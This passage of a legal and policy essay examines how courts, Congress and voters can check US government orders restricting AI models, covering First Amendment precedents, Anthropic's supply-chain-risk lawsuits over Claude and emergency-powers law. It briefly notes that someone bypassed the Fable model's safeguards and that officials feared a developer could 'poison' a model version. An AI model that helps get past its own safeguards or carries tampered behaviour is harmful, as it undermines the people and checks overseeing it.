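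Courts are more demanding when an order restricts expression before publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Officials can sometimes require permission in advance. But under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, they must decide quickly and prove their case, and a court must review the decision promptly.

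Mark and Scher think that a statute requiring approval for AI models could meet conditions like these. They think a law that classified AI research as secret would be harder to defend. To justify that kind of restraint, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The June order had no published standard, no deadline and no provision for judicial review. If the First Amendment applied, these omissions put the order at serious risk of being struck down. Two cases about encryption are the usual starting point for deciding whether the First Amendment applied.

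In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required an export licence to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, in a paper and as source code, the form that programmers write and read. A district court in California held that source code is speech. In 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, largely because they gave officials so much discretion and did not guarantee prompt review. The full court withdrew the panel's ruling when it agreed to rehear *Bernstein*. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case ended without a binding precedent.

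Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that the government may regulate what code does to serve a substantial interest such as national security. The court sent the case back so that a judge could consider the export rules, which the government had since relaxed.

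Model weights are further from ordinary expression than source code is, because nobody writes them or can read them as text. In that respect they resemble a program's object code, which, in Mark and Scher's reading, the Ninth Circuit left unprotected. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms developers write but not the weights.

It is reasonable to reply that people often communicate through files that only machines can read, such as music recordings, and that researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works. The free speech argument is fairly strong for a researcher who releases weights with a paper, and weak for a company that keeps them secret on its own servers. Governments can control open weights effectively only before publication, which is also when a developer's claim to free speech is strongest.

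A model's answers look more like speech because people read them. Mark and Scher would protect text that people create with a model, as they would text created with any other writing tool, without giving the model its own rights. But nobody at the developer chooses or sees most of the answers, and some are working computer code. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

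Even if the answers are speech, Commerce could reply that it was restricting what Fable could do, not the views expressed in its answers. Under the approach in *Junger*, a court would probably accept a narrow ban on answers that help build hacking tools. A ban on two whole models would be much harder to justify, especially if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws.

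### The California ruling on the Pentagon blacklist

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military procurement, but it produced the fullest court rulings so far on how the government may treat an AI developer as a danger. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out mostly undisputed facts.

Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the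 restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

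The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read the statute as aimed at hidden attacks. She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

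She also found the evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government did not contest this, but argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Yet the day after finalising the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

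The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's contract position and would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this and held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, because the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without raising a supply-chain concern and the memo included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to reply beforehand, although it had not shown an urgent need to act.

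Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and switch to another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had acted beyond his legal authority, along with its claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

Much of the ruling would not carry over to an export order. Lin's findings about the statutory definition, the missing procedures and the poor reasoning depended on the APA, so ECRA would have excluded them. The retaliation and due process claims would have remained, but Anthropic would have found both harder to prove against the June order. Both sides agree that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, which gives the government an explanation other than retaliation and some basis for claiming urgency.

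### The D.C. Circuit's ruling the other way

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, like the other acts on the list, has to be malicious. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed.

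According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered authorised.

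Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, describes the rest of the reasoning. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. It excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic did get to respond. On free speech, it accepted that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two, attributing the designation to the failed negotiations.

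The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the two statutes use different words. The different wording reconciles the courts' definitions but not their constitutional findings, because both looked at the same few weeks and came to opposite conclusions about why the government acted and whether it had time to give notice.

Lin's account of the motive is easier to defend because the memo complains about the press. The D.C. Circuit was right that a department close to war may have little time to argue with a supplier, but the Pentagon weakened this argument by continuing to use Claude.

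The disagreement over urgency matters most for future AI emergencies. In August the D.C. Circuit considered a similar complaint from Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that this ruling required the government to give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label, unless it can show a particular need for speed. A developer's right to a hearing before an emergency order may therefore depend on how readily judges accept that an emergency exists.

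Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. She presumably thought the definition did not fit Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed, but gives this one better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with California.

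For now, Anthropic's loss in court matters more than its win. Lin's order permanently blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, and the National Law Review advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding. The Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, although the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

The majority's reading could also affect other developers, because all of them build refusals into their models and a refusal that the Pentagon dislikes could now count as evidence of a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government for not paying its bills would be a risk too.

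### Whether relief comes in time

The June order lasted 18 days. The table shows how long the courts took in the other cases.

| Case | Interim relief | Time from suit to final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California | Granted after 17 days | 171 days |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Refused after 30 days | 200 days |
| *Learning Resources* | Tariffs stayed in force during the case | 304 days |
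| Legion | None before the order ended, 7 days after the suit | No ruling |

If Anthropic had sued over the June order on 15 June, and a judge had acted as quickly as Lin did in March, the injunction would have come on 2 July, two days after Commerce lifted the order. A court on the D.C. Circuit's timetable would have refused Anthropic's request on 15 July.

Courts can move faster when they want to. They resolved the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after a judge first stopped the *New York Times* from publishing, and a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. But a judge acting that quickly must weigh a danger that the government may describe only in secret, and a mistaken injunction could be as hard to reverse as a mistaken release.

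In April, for example, the D.C. Circuit declined to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In the order, reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering in military procurement during a war. They found that the "equitable balance" favoured the government, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. Henderson, who dissented months later, was on the panel but did not prevent the designation from staying in force in the meantime.

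If judges weigh one company's financial loss against a danger to national security, the government will usually win at this stage. An order against a widely used model might change the balance, since it would also harm customers outside the dispute. Legion's suit might have tested this.

A late victory also repairs only some of the damage. Before Lin's first injunction, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the blacklist, and one partner had replaced Claude in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting Anthropic by then.

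Short orders are therefore hard for courts to control, even when no official is trying to avoid judicial review. Commerce began easing the June order four days after Legion sued. No public evidence shows that the suit was the reason, but an official who wanted to avoid a bad precedent could deliberately ease an order after being sued.

### Whether a licensing agency can be independent

Some advocates of licensing want to give the decisions to a body that the president doesn't control, such as ControlAI's proposed bipartisan commission with staggered terms. For most of the past century, Congress could protect such a body by letting the president remove its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

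On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted the order against Anthropic, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the rule covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The Court did not allow Trump to fire a Federal Reserve official, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports.

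An AI regulator would almost certainly exercise executive power, because it would issue licences, investigate developers and order shutdowns. It would have little in common with a central bank, so it would struggle to claim the Federal Reserve's protection against presidential firings. Congress could still give commissioners fixed terms, but a president who disliked a decision could fire the commissioners who made it and appoint others.

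Supporters of presidential control argue that officials with this much power should answer to someone voters elect. That is a fair point about emergency orders, where issuing one wrongly or failing to issue one that is needed could do great harm. It is less reassuring if the president is in a dispute with the company concerned.

H.R. 9917 and H.R. 9925 give their shutdown powers to cabinet secretaries, whom the president could already dismiss, so *Slaughter* hardly affects them. But the case means other safeguards have to replace independence from the president. Congress could write the criteria for an order into the statute, require written findings, or make officials get a judge's approval before a shutdown, as police do for a search. Federal judges would be an independent check because they hold office for life and the president can't fire them.

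### Which orders courts reach

The tariffs were easy for courts to control because they were public, lasted for months, and affected thousands of importers, some of whom were willing to sue. A licensing scheme that a president imposed on the whole AI industry by emergency decree would be vulnerable for the same reasons. Courts can also stop an order when officials reveal an improper motive, as Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had done in their public posts, though officials can learn to post less.

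Courts have the least control over an order when it is short-lived, targets one company, relies on secret government evidence, and is issued under a statute that limits judicial review. The June order met all these conditions, and the company also needed the government's cooperation to resume business. Judges might still have stopped the order on constitutional grounds, but they would have had to act within days and on an incomplete record.

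Informal requests are even harder to challenge in court, because there may be no order to contest. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech. A developer could try to use that rule against a request to delay a model. It would have to show that the request was a threat and that the release was speech, and be willing to sue the officials whose approval it was waiting for. OpenAI waited for approval before launching GPT-5.6.

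A licensing statute could bring more of these decisions before a judge. A refused applicant would have a written decision to appeal, and even H.R. 9917, despite its gaps, lets a developer go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Under the present arrangement, a developer that agrees to wait has no decision to challenge in court.

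## What legislatures can stop

Congress wrote the statutes that let officials restrict AI models, so it can narrow or repeal them. But a president who wants to keep a power can veto the change. When a legislature can't agree, the power continues under most American emergency law but lapses in Britain and under some proposed reforms.

### Ending a declared emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 covers powers, including those in IEEPA, that a president can use only after declaring a national emergency. Congress passed it after a Senate committee set out to study one old emergency and found four still in force.

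The president must name the statutes he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later published order. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president notifies Congress, during the 90 days before, that it will continue. Congress doesn't have to approve the renewal, and the act doesn't limit the number of renewals. Govinfo's *Title 50* requires each house to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on ending the emergency.

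Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that this review would force Congress "to come to grips periodically" with emergencies, but it has not done so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a Senate committee carried out the review twice in 1980, over Iran, and there is no public record of Congress considering whether to end another emergency until 2005. Congress now treats the six-month review as an optional chance to vote.

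Congress has to pass a joint resolution to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 days to report the resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote, and then the other chamber has the same 18 days. Suppose a president declares an AI emergency on 1 February 2027 and a member introduces a resolution that day. One chamber would have to vote by 19 February and the other by 9 March. That is 36 days, twice as long as the June order against Anthropic lasted. The chambers can move faster, and in 2019 the House voted 11 days after President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border.

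A minority of senators can't block such a resolution with a filibuster. But the timetable is part of each house's own rules, and either house can suspend it. The Democratic House did so in 2021 for the Covid-19 emergency, and it never voted on two resolutions that the Senate later passed. Republican leaders tried something similar in February 2026 to prevent votes on Trump's tariff emergencies until August. They failed because three Republicans defected, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

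Even a successful resolution does not undo penalties already incurred, so a company that had broken an AI order would still owe its fine.

Congress could not have used any of this against the June order, because ECRA doesn't require a declared emergency. The shutdown powers in H.R. 9917 and H.R. 9925 don't require one either. To end an order under any of the three, Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill, which has no deadlines and usually needs 60 senators to end debate.

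### *INS v. Chadha* and the lost veto

The 1976 act originally gave Congress a much stronger tool. Both houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. *Fact Sheet*, from the government watchdog POGO, lists this "legislative veto" as one of the act's three main safeguards.

The Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the Attorney General had suspended his deportation. The House then used a power in the immigration statute to overrule the Attorney General. The Court decided 7–2 for Chadha, holding that when Congress changes people's legal rights, both houses must pass the measure and the president must have a chance to veto it. The House had acted alone and bypassed the president. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency also fails this requirement, because it passes both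 houses but does not go to the president.

Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to choose between refusing to delegate a power and delegating it without keeping control. He was largely right about emergency powers. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house.

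At full attendance, a simple majority is 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president who declares an emergency can therefore keep it in force as long as 146 representatives or 34 senators support him.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, in an election fought largely over the cost of living and the war with Iran. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) reports that a recount in Minnesota gave them their 260th House seat on 3 December. They will have 56 senators. Two House seats in Louisiana go to run-offs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The table counts both as Republican.

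| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Democrats | 260 | 56 |
| Republicans needed as well | 30 of 175 | 11 of 44 |

Under the rules before *Chadha*, Democrats could have ended any of Trump's declared emergencies with their own votes. Now they also need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators.

The Senate figure could be reached. Twelve Republican senators voted to end the border emergency in March 2019, and the same number would be enough in the new Senate. The House is harder, because only 14 Republicans there voted to override Trump's veto that month, fewer than half the number Democrats would need now. Absences could help a little, since the two-thirds rule counts only members who vote. But 45 House Republicans would have to stay away before 260 Democrats could override a veto without Republican votes.

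### Past attempts

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies, and one had become law. The table shows the main votes, with figures for 2019 to 2023 from the Congressional Research Service.

| Emergency | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed; override failed in the House, 248–181 |
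| Southern border, autumn 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed; override failed in the Senate, 53–36 |
| Covid-19, March 2022 | No vote | 48–47 | Lapsed |
| Covid-19, November 2022 | No vote | 62–36 | Lapsed |
| Covid-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Signed into law |
| Five sanctions emergencies, 2023 | All defeated; the closest vote was 30–388 | No vote | Emergencies continued |
| Tariffs on Canada | 219–211 in 2026 | 51–48 in 2025 | No law before the Supreme Court ruled |

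Only one resolution succeeded, and the president didn't resist it. Joe Biden had already announced that he would end the Covid-19 emergency in May 2023, and he signed the resolution in April. Trump vetoed both border resolutions. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the first veto, and the Senate fell seven short of overriding the second.

The tariff votes had even less chance of surviving a veto. Six House Republicans voted to end the Canada emergency (The Washington Times, 2026), and four Republican senators had done so in 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, 2026). The Senate also voted 52–48 against the Brazil tariffs. Majorities in both houses could not end the tariffs, but nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources*, a case brought by a few importers, that IEEPA didn't authorise them.

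Failed resolutions still put members on the record and may embarrass a president into compromise. But none of the contested emergencies in the table ended because Congress outvoted a president.

### Money, hearings, letters and confirmations

The most powerful of Congress's other tools is its control over spending, because deadlock over spending works against the president. If he vetoes a spending bill, his departments risk running out of money. Congress could, for example, forbid Commerce to spend money on an "is informed" letter about an AI model unless the department showed the company its evidence within a week. Members would have to be willing to risk a partial government shutdown over the condition. The Senate's 56 Democrats would also need four Republican votes to end debate on the bill.

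In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler appeared at a budget hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was asking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The committee could not refuse the request itself, because a different committee writes the department's budget.

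The hearing produced the fullest official account of how Commerce issued the June order. Kessler said there had been no interagency review because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences, don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

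The committee did not get the evaluation itself, so members still could not tell whether Fable was more dangerous than its rivals. The order had also ended by then. But Kessler did reveal how the government expected other companies to interpret the order. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the officially voluntary pathway in Trump's June executive order. His answer is strong evidence for critics who call the system de facto licensing, because his bureau would use those tools.

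Letters have achieved less. Several senators wrote to the administration about its unpublished testing framework, according to the Center for American Progress, but the framework was still secret in mid-October. Officials ignore Republicans as well as Democrats. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen had sent in October 2025 about security risks in other industries. Since committee chairmen from the president's own party had waited nine months for action, a letter is unlikely to reverse an AI order in days.

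Confirmation votes let the Senate demand answers from a nominee, but only when a post is vacant. They gave senators no leverage over Lutnick or Kessler in June. Removing either by impeachment would take 67 senators, the same number needed to override a veto.

The new majorities will be able to subpoena officials to testify and hand over documents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the White House's ties to industry. Democrats have not decided who will run the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders reportedly opposed one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

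A congressional committee can obtain export records from the Commerce Department. In November the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. A committee might obtain and release the evaluation of Fable in the same way, though an administration can claim the evaluation is classified and fight a subpoena in court for months.

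A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House also aims for speed. When an AI system malfunctions, it plans to consult its contacts in government, industry and intelligence and brief Congress on the causes. A caucus has no subpoena power, but one that could quickly tell members whether an alleged danger was real would have been useful in June.

### Powers that lapse unless the legislature approves

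All these tools require Congress to act, and it has struggled to act on AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill had enough support to pass in September 2026. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote. If an emergency power expired unless Congress approved it, the same inaction would end the power.

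Under Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a minister who makes emergency regulations must declare that they are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. The act's section on *Parliamentary scrutiny* requires the minister to put them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must be recalled. The two houses can also end approved regulations at any time by passing resolutions, which cannot be vetoed. Otherwise, regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

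These are good safeguards, but they apply only if a government uses that act, and British ministers chose not to during the Covid-19 pandemic. A UK Parliament committee found that most of the new restrictions took effect as secondary legislation, which ministers make under existing acts, often without Parliament's prior approval. The Cabinet Office still describes the 2004 act's emergency powers as a last resort. Likewise, if Congress adds a carefully limited emergency power for AI but leaves an easier one in place, officials will probably use the easier one.

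The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), from the Texas Republican Chip Roy, would bring the British default to the United States. A declared emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and each yearly renewal would also need approval. Congress could approve some of the powers a president requested and reject others. A president who failed to get approval could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances during that term.

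Requiring Congress to approve the continuation of an emergency is compatible with *Chadha*, because the approval would be an ordinary law that both houses pass and the president signs. A president would then need a majority in both houses to keep an emergency in force, instead of Congress needing the votes to end it, and either house could end it by doing nothing.

However, the bill exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the emergency statute a president would be most likely to use against a hosted model. For those emergencies, the president would still renew by notice, and Congress would still need a two-thirds vote to stop him. Sponsors may reasonably want to spare Congress a yearly vote on every set of foreign sanctions, which most members support anyway, as the 2023 votes showed. The bill also would not stop Commerce from sending another export letter like the one to Anthropic.

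The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override for any order restricting an AI model, "regardless of the authority used". Since *Chadha*, that override could not be a simple vote of both houses. It would have to be either a law the president can veto or a rule that the order lapses unless Congress approves it, and only the second would restrain a determined president.

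### Ackerman's rising majorities, applied to an AI order

Ackerman thinks simple approval is too weak. In 2004, with terrorism in mind, he proposed letting the executive act alone for about a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Each later extension would last two months and need the support of 60 percent of the legislature the first time, 70 percent the second, and 80 percent every time after that.

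Suppose the United States had adopted this scheme for both houses, and Trump suspended a frontier model on 1 February 2027. In the table, the first extension lasts two months and every member votes.

| Vote due | Share needed | House | Senate | Democrats needed if all Republicans agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Majority | 218 | 51 | 43 in the House, 7 in the Senate |
| 8 April | 60% | 261 | 60 | 86 and 16 |
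| 8 June | 70% | 305 | 70 | 130 and 26 |
| 8 August, then every two months | 80% | 348 | 80 | 173 and 36 |

Trump would need Democratic support from the first week. A Democratic president facing the same Congress could win the first vote without Republican votes, but in April would be one vote short in the House and four short in the Senate. The scheme is meant to give the opposition a veto before the emergency becomes routine, whichever party holds the presidency. From August, 21 senators could end the suspension, whereas under the National Emergencies Act 34 senators are enough to keep an emergency going.

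Ackerman also wanted to stop the government from controlling the evidence. Opposition members would hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency and have full access to documents. The committees would report before each vote, in secret if necessary. Secret reports would suit AI well, since the evidence for an order may include instructions for an attack. If this system had applied to the June order, the first vote would have been due around 19 June, with Congress in session. The Republican majorities of the time might well have approved the order, but opposition members would have read the government's evaluation of Fable before the vote. In reality, they had not seen it by July.

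The scheme is less convincing for a danger that doesn't fade. After a terrorist attack, public fear usually subsides and the police learn more, so it makes sense for emergency powers to get harder to keep. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous six months later. Ackerman himself criticises Poland's fixed limit, which ends an emergency after at most 150 days whatever the circumstances, because it tempts governments to break the law. An 80 percent requirement could do the same. The best answer is for Congress to use the first six months to pass an ordinary licensing law to replace the emergency order.

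Ackerman meant his rules for a constitution, or at least for a framework that politicians would treat as one. If Congress put them in a statute, a later Congress could extend an emergency by passing another ordinary law. Ackerman also acknowledges the objection that once any elaborate emergency system exists, officials may call more problems emergencies to use it. In their reply to him, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) went further and criticised the whole habit of talking about leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril.

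### Whether legislatures ever refuse

An approval rule achieves little if legislators approve whatever the government asks for. In the committee debate on Britain's 2004 act, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* reproduces, one member said he would expect Parliament to approve emergency regulations whenever the government had a majority. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act by overwhelming margins. Israel's parliament can renew its state of emergency each year by a simple majority, and it had never let the emergency end when Ackerman wrote. Ackerman assumed that the first vote after an attack would succeed, so he placed the obstacles at later votes.

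Votes in Congress since 2019, however, suggest that an approval rule would have ended some emergencies. Trump declared the border emergency on 15 February 2019, and by 14 March both houses had voted against it, including a Senate with a Republican majority. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* would have covered that emergency, because the declaration did not rest on IEEPA, and the emergency would have ended after 30 days, on 17 March, unless both houses approved it. If members had voted the same way, it would have ended then. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. The Senate also voted twice in 2022 to end the Covid-19 emergency. Under an approval rule, the Senate's refusal to renew that emergency would have been enough to end it.

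These cases don't show that legislators would refuse emergency powers in a crisis, because members forced votes on the emergencies they most wanted to contest, and few people saw the border or Canadian trade as a sudden danger to their lives. The record suggests that legislators defer when a threat is fresh and widely accepted, but may refuse when they doubt the threat or have had time to think about it. They would probably accept a suspension readily after a mass-casualty attack that used AI, but might not accept an order like the one in June, when the developer disputed how serious the weakness was.

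A legislature can also refuse for bad reasons. In the new Congress, an approval rule would let Democrats end a declared emergency without any Republican votes, even if the danger was real and their only reason was distrust of the president. Letting members of both parties see the evidence would reduce that risk but not remove it.

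## Elections and public opinion as a limit

Voters can punish a president whom courts and Congress fail to restrain. In November 2026 they took both houses of Congress from President Trump's party, and more than half told pollsters that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But many of the winners who campaigned on AI wanted the government to control it more tightly, so the election may lead to more shutdown powers as well as more checks on them.

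### Posner and Vermeule's claim

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that politics restrains a modern American president more than law does. Crises move too fast for Congress, so it gives the executive broad powers, and judges usually defer. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they consider statutes meant to restrain the executive, such as the War Powers Act of 1973, dead letters, and think the Administrative Procedure Act works only because it is flexible enough to let the government do what it needs to.

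Posner and Vermeule think a president is "in some ways more constrained than ever before", because he needs public support. To win it, he has to show that he is acting in good faith, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent body check his claims. In June the administration announced no step of this kind, such as showing opposition members its evidence against Fable or asking an outside laboratory to repeat the test.

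A reviewer in The Austrian, a magazine of the libertarian Mises Institute, replies that such gestures can mislead. Franklin Roosevelt appointed supposed opponents to high office but made sure they supported his policies. A sincere leader can also be badly wrong. Lutnick, for example, could have honestly believed that Fable was dangerous and still misjudged it.

Other critics think the book underrates law. According to Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound*, the APA's vague standards help judges more than presidents, because judges can decide how strictly to examine an agency's decision. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, opens at the White House on 25 September 2008, during the financial crisis. The episode offers evidence for both sides. The Federal Reserve had already rescued the insurer AIG without a new law, but the Treasury needed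 Congress to approve its $700 billion bailout, and the House rejected the first version four days later.

The tariff case of 2026 favours the critics. The Supreme Court ended Trump's emergency tariffs in February, more than eight months before the midterm elections. Posner and Vermeule could answer that judges find it easier to rule against an unpopular policy, and that a ruling matters partly because voters dislike a president who breaks the law. Both may be true, which makes it hard to separate legal limits from political ones. But if a statute keeps most challenges out of court, as export law does, limits on the president depend more on politics.

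### What voters would need

Voters can restrain an emergency power only if they know that officials have used it, can judge whether the use was justified, care enough to change their vote, and get to vote before it is too late.

The public knew about the June order because a popular product disappeared and Anthropic explained why. If Commerce had sent its private letter before the launch, customers might only have noticed that a model was late. They know why GPT-5.6 was late because OpenAI told them. Voters therefore depend on disclosures from companies that need the government's goodwill. The August framework doesn't help voters while it remains unpublished.

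People can know about an order and still lack the information to judge it. The government kept its evaluation of Fable secret, and if no attack follows a suspension, the order may have prevented one or there may never have been a danger. A failure to act is much easier to recognise after a disaster. This gives a cautious politician a reason to suspend too many models, although opposition from customers who lose a useful product discourages this.

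Few people were likely to change parties because they lost access to two models for 18 days, especially when Anthropic's other models and its competitors' products still worked. Many voters cared about AI, but mostly for other reasons.

Timing is the hardest condition to meet. Commerce lifted the order 18 weeks before the midterms. Trump was not on the ballot, the Constitution bars him from a third term, and Lutnick holds an appointed post. If Commerce sent a similar letter in December 2026, voters would have to wait until November 2028 for the next regular federal election. Opinion polls can put pressure on a president much sooner, but they only measure reactions to what the public has heard. The reviewer in Law & Liberty thinks Posner and Vermeule could have made more of polling.

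### Whether voters reward preparation

Natural disasters provide useful evidence because presidents can't cause them but can choose how much to spend before and after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results in more than 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year, and disaster damage.

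When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

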